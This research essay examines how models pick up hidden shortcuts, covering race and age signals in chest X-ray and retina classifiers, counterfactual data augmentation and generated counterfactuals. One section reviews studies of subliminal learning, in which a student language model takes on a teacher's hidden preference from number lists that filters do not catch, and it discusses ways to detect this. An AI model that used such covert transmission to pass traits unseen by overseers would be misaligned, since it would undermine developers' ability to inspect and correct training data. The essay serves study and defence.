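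Standard accuracy tests can miss a growing shortcut. When Sharma trained part of one foundation model further on the PAPILA dataset, the model's AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and the patient's age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

Sharma did not test race. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used Stanford X-rays and erased race, age and sex together from the features of two foundation models, but they did not match patients. They measured how much higher the underdiagnosis rate was for some groups than for the largest group in the same demographic category.

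| Gap in underdiagnosis rate, in percentage points | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40, BiomedCLIP | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| Patients under 40, RAD-DINO | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Black patients, BiomedCLIP | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Black patients, RAD-DINO | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The gaps for younger patients clearly shrank, but the larger of the two changes for Black patients could be due to chance. Even a clear change for Black patients would not have shown that the models relied on race, because the researchers erased age at the same time. The remaining gap doesn't rule out reliance on race either, because the method only stops linear classifiers from predicting an attribute. A small neural network could still predict race from RAD-DINO's features after erasure, with an AUC of 0.67, down from 0.80.

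### Equal ranking, unequal errors

A model can distinguish sick from healthy patients equally well in two groups, as measured by AUC, and still make more mistakes of one kind in one of them. Its error rates, unlike its AUC, depend on the threshold above which it reports a disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared AUC and error rates across racial groups for 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine feature sources and 13 findings. Each model applied one threshold to all patients.

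| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

A false positive here means that a model reports a disease the patient does not have, which is the opposite of underdiagnosis. Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically gave false positives for 13% of X-rays of Hispanic patients without the finding, compared with 28% for White patients. But they detected only 50% of cases in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients.

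Finding no significant differences in AUC doesn't show that the models rank all groups equally well. In Boston, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, so the test could have missed fairly large ones.

Equal AUCs would not rule out reliance on race either. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 1.7 for sick ones. With a threshold of 0.86, the model detects 80% of cases and gives false positives for 19% of healthy patients. If it recognises one racial group and lowers every score in that group by 0.5, it detects only 63% of the group's cases and gives false positives for 9% of its healthy patients. The AUC within the group is still 0.89, because lowering every score by the same amount does not change the ranking. A model that used race in this way would produce much the same pattern that Lotfinia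 and colleagues found.

Differences in age or in how staff take the images could also produce the race difference in false positives. The researchers therefore compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital and in the same X-ray view. The race difference was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. Differences in disease severity or in patients' other illnesses could still explain some of it.

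The difference did not depend much on how the features were made. It was about 9 per 100 for the nine public sources of features, about 10 for networks the researchers trained on racially balanced data, and about 9 for a network with random weights. The random network had learned nothing about race, but the final classifier still learned from patient data, and the *Algorithmic encoding* results show that random features can retain some information about race. The models may therefore rely on race even when nothing in the underlying network's training encouraged it.

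Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals look at the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. But a correction may not work on new data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six chest X-ray data sets from around the world, plus images of skin and eyes, to study whether models that use demographic shortcuts make unfair predictions, both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, models that the researchers had corrected to be fair on the original data were not consistently fair on new data. A hospital that buys a corrected model would need to test it again on its own patients.

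### What the tests require

None of these tests requires anyone to see the feature that carries the demographic signal. Brown and colleagues trained a second output to predict race from examples, Sharma computed an age direction as the difference between two averages, and Lotfinia and colleagues only had to sort the models' scores by group. A radiologist who cannot see race in an X-ray can still check whether a model makes more errors for Black patients.

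Researchers need to know the attribute for each patient they include, but often they don't know it. Of the six chest X-ray data sets that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only the two from Boston and Stanford record race. Even in the Boston set, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had no race or insurance data for about 100,000 X-rays, because the hospital had collected this information only for patients admitted to intensive care. The Stanford file that Askari and Golnari used records race, but it counts Hispanic patients within the other racial groups, so nobody could use it to find a gap that affects Hispanic patients in particular.

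Leaving out an attribute can also make another one look responsible for its effect. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUC, although none did within Boston or Stanford. Racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. The researchers could check this only because they knew where each X-ray came from. Sharma could not check for effects of the hospital or scanner, so some of the apparent age and sex shortcuts could partly reflect where or how staff took the images.

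If a model relied on an attribute that nobody had recorded, such as a patient's occupation, researchers could not train an output to predict it, erase it, match patients on it or compare error rates between groups defined by it. They might notice a gap in error rates between recorded groups related to it, but they would not know the cause. They could go back and ask patients about their occupation, but they could not ask about an attribute that nobody has thought of.

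## Why can an expert not write a counterfactual for a feature they have no concept of?

An expert writing a counterfactual input has to decide what to change, and they can't decide to change a feature they have no concept of. This argument holds up fairly well for edits to the hidden feature itself. But an expert can sometimes stop a model from relying on a hidden feature by editing something else, without knowing that the hidden feature exists.

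### The argument in steps

The argument is easiest to check with its premises written out:

1. To write a label-preserving edit, an expert has to choose a feature that should not matter, change it in the input, and know that the label stays the same.
2. An expert cannot choose a feature without some concept of it.
3. An expert who cannot perceive a feature in the input cannot change it deliberately, or check whether someone else has changed it.
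4. Models use some features that experts have no concept of, and others that experts cannot perceive.
5. Experts therefore cannot write label-preserving edits for those features.
6. Experts can therefore never use counterfactual inputs to stop a model from relying on those features.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that reads doctors' notes from several hospitals and predicts the diagnosis. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their doctors write, so the classifier learns to use formatting and does worse at new hospitals. An expert can perceive and name writing style, so they can rewrite a note in another hospital's style and keep the diagnosis the same.

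An expert cannot begin to write a counterfactual for non-robust features, because these features have no names. Adversarial training does change such patterns, but a program searches for the change, and the developer specifies only its maximum size.

The third premise is a little too strong, because an expert could check an edit with an instrument. For example, a network that predicts race from X-rays could score an edited X-ray. But the expert would then be relying on one network's output to correct another network, with no way to confirm that output by eye.

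### Race has a name, but nobody can draw it

Race in a chest X-ray meets the second premise but not the third, because radiologists can understand a request to change it but cannot make the change or check the result.

The right label can also be disputed, because the request can mean different things. Feder and colleagues illustrate a general version of this problem with an online forum that shows a male or female icon beside each post. Suppose that red and blue female icons affect readers differently, but nobody recorded the colour. "Using the female icon" then covers two changes with different effects. Statisticians use the term "consistency" for the assumption that this does not happen.

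"Changing the patient's race" is even less clearly a single change. It could mean altering only the pattern that reveals race and keeping the patient's body and illness as they are, in which case the diagnosis stays the same by definition. It could also mean imagining that the patient had lived as a member of another group, perhaps with different work, housing and health care. Chen and colleagues suggested that stress, nutrition and access to care leave traces in the body, and these could also affect whether the patient has the disease, so the diagnosis might have to change too.

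Researchers can stipulate what stays the same in a counterfactual, as Feder and colleagues do when they hold the diagnosis fixed while changing the hospital. But fixing the diagnosis doesn't determine how advanced the disease should be or which of the patient's other conditions should stay, so two careful radiologists could agree on the label and still have different images in mind.

### Editing what matters instead

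Experts may still be able to correct such a model, because they can make label-changing edits as well as label-preserving ones. To make a label-changing edit, an expert needs a concept of what matters for the label and must keep everything else fixed, but doesn't have to know what "everything else" contains.

For example, Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite 2,500 film reviews and told them not to make unnecessary changes. Two workers rewrote each review, earning 65 cents for about five minutes' work per rewrite. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%.

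Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews gave a lot of weight to "romantic", "my", "will" and "has" as signs of a positive review, and to "horror", "script", "minutes" and "your" as signs of a negative one. An expert might guess that "horror" predicts a bad review, but would probably not think to list "has" as a shortcut to remove. The workers did not need to list these words. They had no reason to change them, so the words stopped predicting the label, just as genre did.

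The rewrites also helped on other kinds of text. The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their rewrites. The Bi-LSTM is a small network trained from scratch, while BERT had already been trained on a large amount of text.

| Test data | Bi-LSTM, originals only | Bi-LSTM, with rewrites | BERT, originals only | BERT, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
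| Amazon product reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

BERT gained less, probably because it had depended less on the odd words. Its accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

In a follow-up, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compare the worker to a simulator that produces the review the writer would have written if they had felt the opposite way. They also tested whether the text outside the passages that people had picked out as relevant was dispensable. Replacing the relevant passages with random words lowered a simple classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews by about 29%. Replacing everything else lowered its accuracy on film reviews by about 10%, but raised its accuracy on Yelp reviews by 1.5%.

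All of these words are visible, so the experiment does not show that the method works on features nobody can perceive. But the method does not require anyone to perceive the features. Keeping everything else fixed is also easy in text, since a word stays the same unless somebody retypes it.

### A worked example

A small model shows what happens to a feature that really is hidden. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of three features, a, b and h, equals y plus independent random noise. An expert can see a and b, which are relevant to the task and each have a noise variance of 1. Nobody can see h, which is the most predictive of the three because its noise variance is only 0.25.

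The best classifier weights each feature by 1 divided by its noise variance, so the weights are 1, 1 and 4. It predicts +1 when a + b + 4h is positive. This sum has a mean of 6 times the label and a noise variance of 1 + 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 6, so the noise has a standard deviation of 2.45. The classifier is wrong only when the noise exceeds 6, or 2.45 standard deviations, in the wrong direction, so it is right 99.3% of the time.

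Now suppose h is a shortcut. In deployment, it follows a coin flip instead of the label, with the same noise as before. When the coin matches the label, accuracy is still 99.3%. When it doesn't, the total centres on −2 times the label, and accuracy is 20.7%. Average accuracy is 60%.

The expert knows nothing about h but can edit a. In an example with a = 1.3, b = 0.4, h = 0.9 and the label +1, the expert lowers a by 2, to −0.7, and changes the label to −1. The training set now contains b = 0.4 and h = 0.9 once with each label. Across the whole set, h does not predict the label, so its weight drops to zero. Unfortunately, b loses all its weight for the same reason.

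| Training data | Weights on a, b and h | Accuracy while h follows the label | Accuracy once h stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1, 1, 4 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| With edits to a | 1, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| With edits to a and b | 1, 1, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| With edits that shift a, b and h together | 1, 1, 4 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

An expert who doesn't know that h exists can still get the best result possible without h by editing both a and b, so "never" is too strong.

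The last row shows how the method can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the expert uses an editing tool that has learned what examples of each label look like. When the expert uses it to change a, it also shifts b and h to match the new label. The edited examples then have the same features as ordinary examples of that label, so training on them changes nothing. The expert would see a and b change as they should, but couldn't see that h had also changed. Generative models, which redraw an image on request, carry this risk.

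A small accidental change to h does much less harm. If the tool changes a and b completely but moves h only a tenth of the way towards the new label, a least-squares fit gives a, b and h weights in the ratio 1 to 1 to 0.09. If it moves h halfway, the ratio is 1 to 1 to 1, so h's weight is still far below its original 4. "Everything else stays fixed" therefore only has to be roughly true, at least for a classifier this simple.

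A neural network that recognises edited examples could learn to rely on h in the originals and do the opposite in the edited ones, so it would still use the shortcut on ordinary inputs. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But the better results on Amazon and Yelp suggest that networks trained on the reviews did not learn to do this to any great extent.

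### From film reviews to X-rays

For a chest X-ray, the equivalent would be to add or remove fluid around the lungs and leave the rest of the image alone. A radiologist knows what the fluid looks like and would not need to know how the image reveals race. This local edit should preserve most of the race signal, since networks could still predict race well after Gichoya and colleagues blacked out any one ninth of the image. The edited image would carry the opposite fluid label, so race would become less useful for predicting fluid.

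I know of no law of optics that makes this easy, though.

Removing fluid from a lung image requires replacing pixels, and the software that fills them in may alter fine patterns that nobody can see. A radiologist can confirm that the fluid is gone, but not that those patterns are unchanged.

Non-robust features are a harder case. To turn a cat into a dog, an editor has to replace the ears, the fur and most of the face. If Springer and colleagues are right that visible parts and fine patterns are entangled, replacing these parts also removes the invisible patterns that predict "cat". The edit then resembles the last row of the table, in which the hidden feature changes with the label.

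Training on an expert's edits also discards useful information when the hidden feature h is real signal, because the weight of h falls to zero whether or not h would have stopped predicting the label. If doctors edited only the signs they knew, training on those edits would teach a network to ignore the rest, including the unfamiliar signs of pain in knee X-rays.

### Editing only part of what matters

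In the worked example, the model loses feature *b* when only *a* is edited. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that such incomplete editing can make a model worse than no editing. In the linear model it analyses, the relevant and spurious features are equally informative in training, but the spurious ones become pure noise when the model is used. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model that ignores the spurious features. Incomplete edits increase this error if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

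The same thing happens in the a, b, h example if h is a weaker clue, with a noise variance of 4 instead of 0.25. A classifier trained without any edits then gives h a weight of only 0.25 and is still right 90.6% of the time after h stops following the label. Editing a alone lowers accuracy to 84.1%, because the classifier stops using the good feature b as well as the minor shortcut h.

Joshi and He tested for this effect on a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction, the model learns to check verbs. It may then miss a contradiction created by changing two children to three. The researchers sorted existing edits by type, trained a model on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400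 originals.

Training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replace words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation. Training on broader edits carried over better to other kinds of edits. In a second task, yes-or-no question answering, training on word replacements raised accuracy on changes of quantity from 61.0% to 70.8%. An expert therefore cannot assume that incomplete edits are harmless, though they do not always lower accuracy.

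With the number of examples held constant, models did better on a different data set when the training edits covered more types of change. Collecting more edits in the usual way did not have the same effect. Edited data beat ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because workers kept making the same sorts of change. When two workers rewrote the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

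Workers' habits can also strengthen a shortcut, even one based on a word they can see and understand. Sentences with words such as "not" were already more likely to be labelled contradictions, and the edited data made this imbalance worse. On sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on the original data and 55.7% after training on the edited data.

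Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) argue in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that label-preserving edits have a similar weakness. They imagine a classifier that should predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, and the rest are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers sound positive when they like something and negative when they don't. Sarcastic ones sound positive when they dislike something and neutral when they like it.

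An annotator has to rewrite a review with a positive tone as if the reviewer had felt the opposite. The annotator assumes the reviewer was sincere, which is right 90% of the time, and writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic, the correct version would have a neutral tone. If annotators always go with the likelier guess, nobody writes the neutral version, and the classifier gets no examples that train it to treat a neutral tone like the others.

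Mouli and colleagues prove that this gap can arise but do not measure how often it matters in practice. They propose giving annotators all the likely contexts instead of letting them guess, but a context such as sarcasm can be included only if somebody has thought of it.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Text can carry a signal no reader would notice, even though it seems like the safest place for edits by hand because people can read every word. In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, a language model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from another model's output that seems unrelated to it.

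Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

1. They gave a model, the teacher, standing instructions saying that it loves a certain animal.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. They threw out any answer that contained something other than correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
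4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those answers, without the instructions.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

As a control, the researchers trained another student on numbers from a model that had no such instructions. They confirmed the effect for several animals and also found it for politicians. In one version, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher instructed to love Trump named him in about 78%.

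The effect is inconsistent, however. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and one of the three models, Ministral, hardly picked up any preferences.

### Looking for the signal

Van der Weijden and colleagues checked whether the teacher's numbers looked unusual. Some numbers, such as 123 and 678, appeared too often, but this was also true in the control data. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of list apart did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. The researchers concluded that no specific number carries the preference.

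That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An AUC of 0.53 may be due to chance, but if it is real, small differences can add up over many lists, as with the 10,000 weak pixels. The student trains on 10,000 lists. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for race, and assuming the lists are independent, someone who compared batches of only 1,000 could tell the two sources apart with an AUC of about 0.99.

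Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the frequencies of the numbers can carry much of the preference. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so that the order carried no information. In small Pythia models, these lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models, they passed on only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal there must depend on the order or the context.

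For Pythia, a person could write down much of the carrier as a table of frequencies, but they could not learn from the table that the carrier stood for elephants. In the X-ray case, by contrast, people know the attribute but cannot find the carrier.

Reading the data is more likely to reveal a hidden preference when the data consists of ordinary sentences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a variant of subliminal learning called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday questions and a filter removes any answer that hints at the teacher's preference. Later investigations found that subtle traces survived the filter, and that people and language models could often identify the preference from them.

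### Is it an artefact of one training method?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on how researchers train the student. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts a large model with limited computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix.

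Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at an intermediate rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and not at all when they trained every weight in the model. Transfer also depended on the surrounding text. In one test, a student trained with the model's default instructions named wolves 50% of the time with those instructions and 13% without them.

Feng and colleagues overturned part of this in November. The earlier study had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks, but low ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, preference transfer no longer peaked at the middle ranks and was strongest at the lowest. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of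 the time. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full training, in Pythia.

Subliminal learning does not require LoRA, though LoRA makes a large difference when data are limited. The same lists of training data can be almost harmless to one student and strongly affect another, so anyone inspecting them would have to know how the developer planned to use them.

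### Why this is not an ordinary shortcut

Shortcuts are features of the input, but a question about the student model's favourite animal contains no hidden pattern that points to owls. The signal was in the training answers, and it changed how the student responds to unrelated questions, so editing the question would not help.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, helps explain how this can happen. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. For squared error, the reasoning is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs for some input respond to small changes in the weights. The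 teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative, whatever the input was. Lists of numbers will do as well as essays about owls, as long as the trait affects the outputs at all.

The theorem does not directly cover a teacher that gets its preference from instructions, because the teacher's weights are the same as the student's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that, in this case, the instructions act much like a fixed direction added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns to add a similar direction itself. When the researchers removed the teacher's direction from the training data, the student no longer picked up the preference. The theorem also does not explain why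 Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though usually much weaker, between models with different starting weights.

An expert could not correct the student by editing the lists by hand, because the lists have no correct label. For example, 654 is no better a continuation than 571. The useful counterfactual is the list that the same teacher would have written without its preference. No person could write that list, but a computer can easily generate it once somebody knows which instruction to leave out. The control student trains on lists made this way.

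Egan and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody knows what the trait is. They have the same teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks, train a separate student on each, and record how each student's weights change. The skills learned should differ between students, but the trait should appear about equally in all of them, so they look for the direction of weight change that is most consistent across students. In tests with animal preferences, exaggerating this direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to read the exaggerated answers and work out what, if anything, has changed.

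## Can a machine make the counterfactual and leave the expert to judge it?

A program can make the counterfactual when the expert can't. It searches for a realistic change that makes a classifier switch its answer, and the expert only has to judge whether the correct label changed too, so nobody has to think of the feature in advance. This works well for shortcuts that people can see once they are pointed out. Hidden features are harder, because the expert still judges by eye and the search covers only changes the program can generate.

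### Redrawing the image until the answer changes

Bender, Anders and colleagues developed their method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) for a laboratory task. To test whether a chemical harms fertility, toxicologists count follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in slices of rat ovary. They tell growing follicles from primordial (resting) ones by the extra layers of granulosa cells around the egg.

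A network trained on about 1,600 follicles did well on test images. Heatmaps of the pixels behind its decisions suggested that it wasn't using the cell layers, but they didn't show what it was using. The researchers then trained a classifier on cut-outs of single follicles and had a generative model redraw each one until its label changed. To turn a primordial follicle into a "growing" one, the model made it bigger without adding cells. The classifier had apparently learned to go by size, which gives the correct label for about 82% of the follicles in a later version of the data set.

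Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such images to correct the classifier:

1. A generative model alters a training image until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label. The 2023 version continues until the classifier is 80% confident.
2. A teacher, who may be a person, compares the two images and decides whether the correct label has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. If it has, the 2023 version adds the image with its new label, while later versions discard it.
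4. The developers retrain the classifier on the larger set and repeat the process.

Enlarging a primordial follicle is therefore a label-preserving edit, and the enlarged follicle goes back into the training set as "primordial". An expert who had never thought about size would still label it correctly by looking at the cells.

Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by tracking the share of altered images in which the teacher agrees that the label changed. They cannot rely on held-out images, because these usually contain the same shortcut. In one experiment, this share rose along with accuracy on data without the shortcut, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

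### How well it works, and who the teacher was

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* tested CFKD on five data sets in October 2025. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut, so a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores about 50%.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
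| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in a tissue slide | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of follicle | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The main competing methods had an advantage because the researchers gave them information about which images contained the shortcut, which CFKD doesn't need. CFKD also still worked when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. In that case, methods that give more weight to exceptions have no exceptions to use.

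Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods when training images were scarce and again found CFKD the most consistent. Bender also led the work on CFKD, so this isn't independent confirmation.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was an "oracle" rather than a human expert. The oracle was a second network trained on data in which the shortcut did not predict the label. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who had such data should train the classifier on it instead. The results mostly show how well CFKD can work with a very good judge.

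There is less evidence from human teachers. In the 2025 study, a person judged only the images of squares, and their answers improved the classifier, but less than the oracle's did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the extra images help only if the teacher judges them well.

One of the 2023 experiments comes closer to testing a hidden feature. The researchers made photographs of faces up to 24 steps (out of 255) brighter or darker, so that brightness always matched whether the person was blond. On photographs without this link, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%. CFKD raised it towards the oracle's 91%, and a human teacher had much the same effect as the oracle. The researchers note that in some pairs it is "not that obvious" what the generative model changed. The teacher could still answer because the question was about hair colour,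 not about the change. But a shift of 24 steps is visible to anyone who looks for it, so the experiment does not test a feature that people cannot perceive.

The choice of generative method matters at least as much as the teacher. The 2025 study tried three other methods in place of its own. None improved the tumour classifier, and only one improved the classifier of squares. Some did not converge on a usable change, and others offered too little variety or favoured features that cover few pixels.

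### Training on the images without a judge

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, left out the expert altogether. They extended the experiment in which networks learned from photographs that looked mislabelled, but made the changes plausible instead of invisible. For each image x they picked a target label t at random and searched for the altered image x′ that minimises

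|x′ − x|² + γ·L(x′, t) − τ·q(x′, t) + β·(number of values changed)

L is low when the classifier predicts t, and q is high when x′ resembles real images of class t. The other two terms keep the change small and confined to few pixels. The researchers labelled each altered image as t, trained a new network on these images, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

On pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, the new network was 86.5% accurate, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. Its accuracy in its worst group was higher, at 76.1% compared with 65.0%. Networks trained on three kinds of change without the plausibility term scored between 56.6% and 63.0% in their worst groups. On a second data set, of large and small dogs, the paper reports an advantage over these other kinds of change but not over ordinary training.

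The result is surprising, because CFKD would often give the same image the opposite label. If the search turns a landbird into a "waterbird" by putting water behind it, a CFKD teacher keeps the label "landbird". Sadiku and colleagues label it "waterbird", which should strengthen the shortcut. Their method can help only if the search changes the birds more than the backgrounds. The search may do this because its changes have to be plausible or because they have to affect few pixels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Nobody checks the labels, so a developer couldn't count on the same result with another shortcut.

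### Which changes could experts interpret?

An expert can also use generated images to find out what a classifier relies on. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this for eight classifiers of chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the outer eye. Their generator has thousands of internal settings, each altering one aspect of the picture. A program turned each setting up and down on 1,000 images and kept the settings that often changed the classifier's answer. A panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists then watched animations of the changes.

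| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker (retina) | Wider veins | Already known |
| Low haemoglobin (outer eye) | Fewer visible blood vessels | Already known |
| Low haemoglobin (outer eye) | More eyeliner | Reflects sex and age |
| High blood sugar (outer eye) | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
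| Black patient (chest X-ray) | More conspicuous bones | Possibly denser bone, cause unknown |
| Black patient (chest X-ray) | Smaller upper lungs | Possibly differences in lung disease or screening |
| Black patient (chest X-ray) | Lower collarbones | Possibly the patient's position |

The last three rows identify parts of the race signal, whereas Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any by filtering and cutting up X-rays. These parts probably don't explain much of the signal. Lang and colleagues' race classifier had an AUC of 0.96, and they did not measure how much of that the three changes explain. The collarbones look higher in X-rays taken from the front, often at the bedside. In this data set, 76% of White patients' X-rays were taken from the front, compared with 69% of Black patients'. By the earlier formula for a clue with two values, knowing the view alone would give an AUC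 of only about 0.54.

The table also makes the experts look more successful than they were. The program found 42 changes, but the panel examined only 15 in detail. Lang and colleagues explain that one expert in each field had chosen those 15, partly because they were easy to see and seemed physiologically plausible. In other cases, the experts could see something changing in the animation but could not describe or explain it.

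A convincing interpretation may also be wrong. One change widened a pale ring around the cornea that is common in older people. Before the medical experts knew whether the ring raised or lowered the classifier's prediction of high blood sugar, they suggested that it was associated with poorly controlled diabetes. But a wider ring made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar. The experts then proposed that the sickest patients had left the screening programme, so the older ones who remained were healthier. This may be true, but they had also found a plausible reason for the opposite result.

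CFKD requires less of an expert than Lang and colleagues required of their panel. A radiologist who cannot say what changed between two images may still be able to say that the patient has fluid around the lungs in both.

### When the expert sees no difference

Suppose a program alters an X-ray and a classifier switches from "fluid" to "no fluid", but the two images look identical to the radiologist. The radiologist will naturally give both the same label. If the program altered only the pattern that reveals race, that label is correct, and training on the new image teaches the classifier to ignore the pattern. The radiologist has then helped correct the classifier's reliance on a feature that nobody involved could see or describe.

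The expert's answer is wrong if the program altered a real sign of disease that doctors have not learned to see, such as whatever reveals blood pressure in photographs of the retina. If an eye doctor sees no difference between the original and altered photographs and keeps the label "high blood pressure", the classifier may learn to ignore a useful signal.

In the earlier example with two visible features and a hidden feature h, suppose the program adds a copy of every training example with h reversed, and the expert keeps every label. Then h loses all its weight, as it did when the expert edited both visible features, whether or not h was a shortcut.

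| | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after "same label" |
|---|---|---|
| h is a shortcut | 60.0% | 92.1% |
| h is real signal | 99.3% | 92.1% |

With these numbers, "same label" is the better answer on average if the chance that h is a shortcut is above about 18%. If h is a weaker clue, with a noise variance of 4 instead of 0.25, the threshold is about 43%, though the choice of answer then affects accuracy less. The expert cannot work out the chance that h is a shortcut by looking harder at the two images.

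The expert's reliability depends on where the label comes from. Hair is blond if it looks blond, so someone who sees no change in the hair is almost certainly right that the label hasn't changed. Most of the labels in the CFKD experiments are like this. High blood pressure is different because the label comes from a measurement, not the photograph. A doctor could normally check the label by measuring the patient again, but an altered photograph has no matching patient to measure.

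*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) points out that this lack of a correct answer makes generated medical images hard to validate. The study avoided the problem by adding its own shortcut, a black dot in the middle of 90% of the chest X-rays of sick patients. Success with a known dot doesn't show that a method would handle an unknown pattern correctly.

In the 2025 version of CFKD, a human teacher can only use an image or discard it. When the label comes from a measurement, it would be safer to set aside the pairs that look identical and check whether the classifier's scores still match the measurements at another hospital. If the expert always answers "same label" to invisible changes, no expert is needed, because a program could keep the original label automatically, as adversarial training does for small changes.

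### Changes the generator never offers

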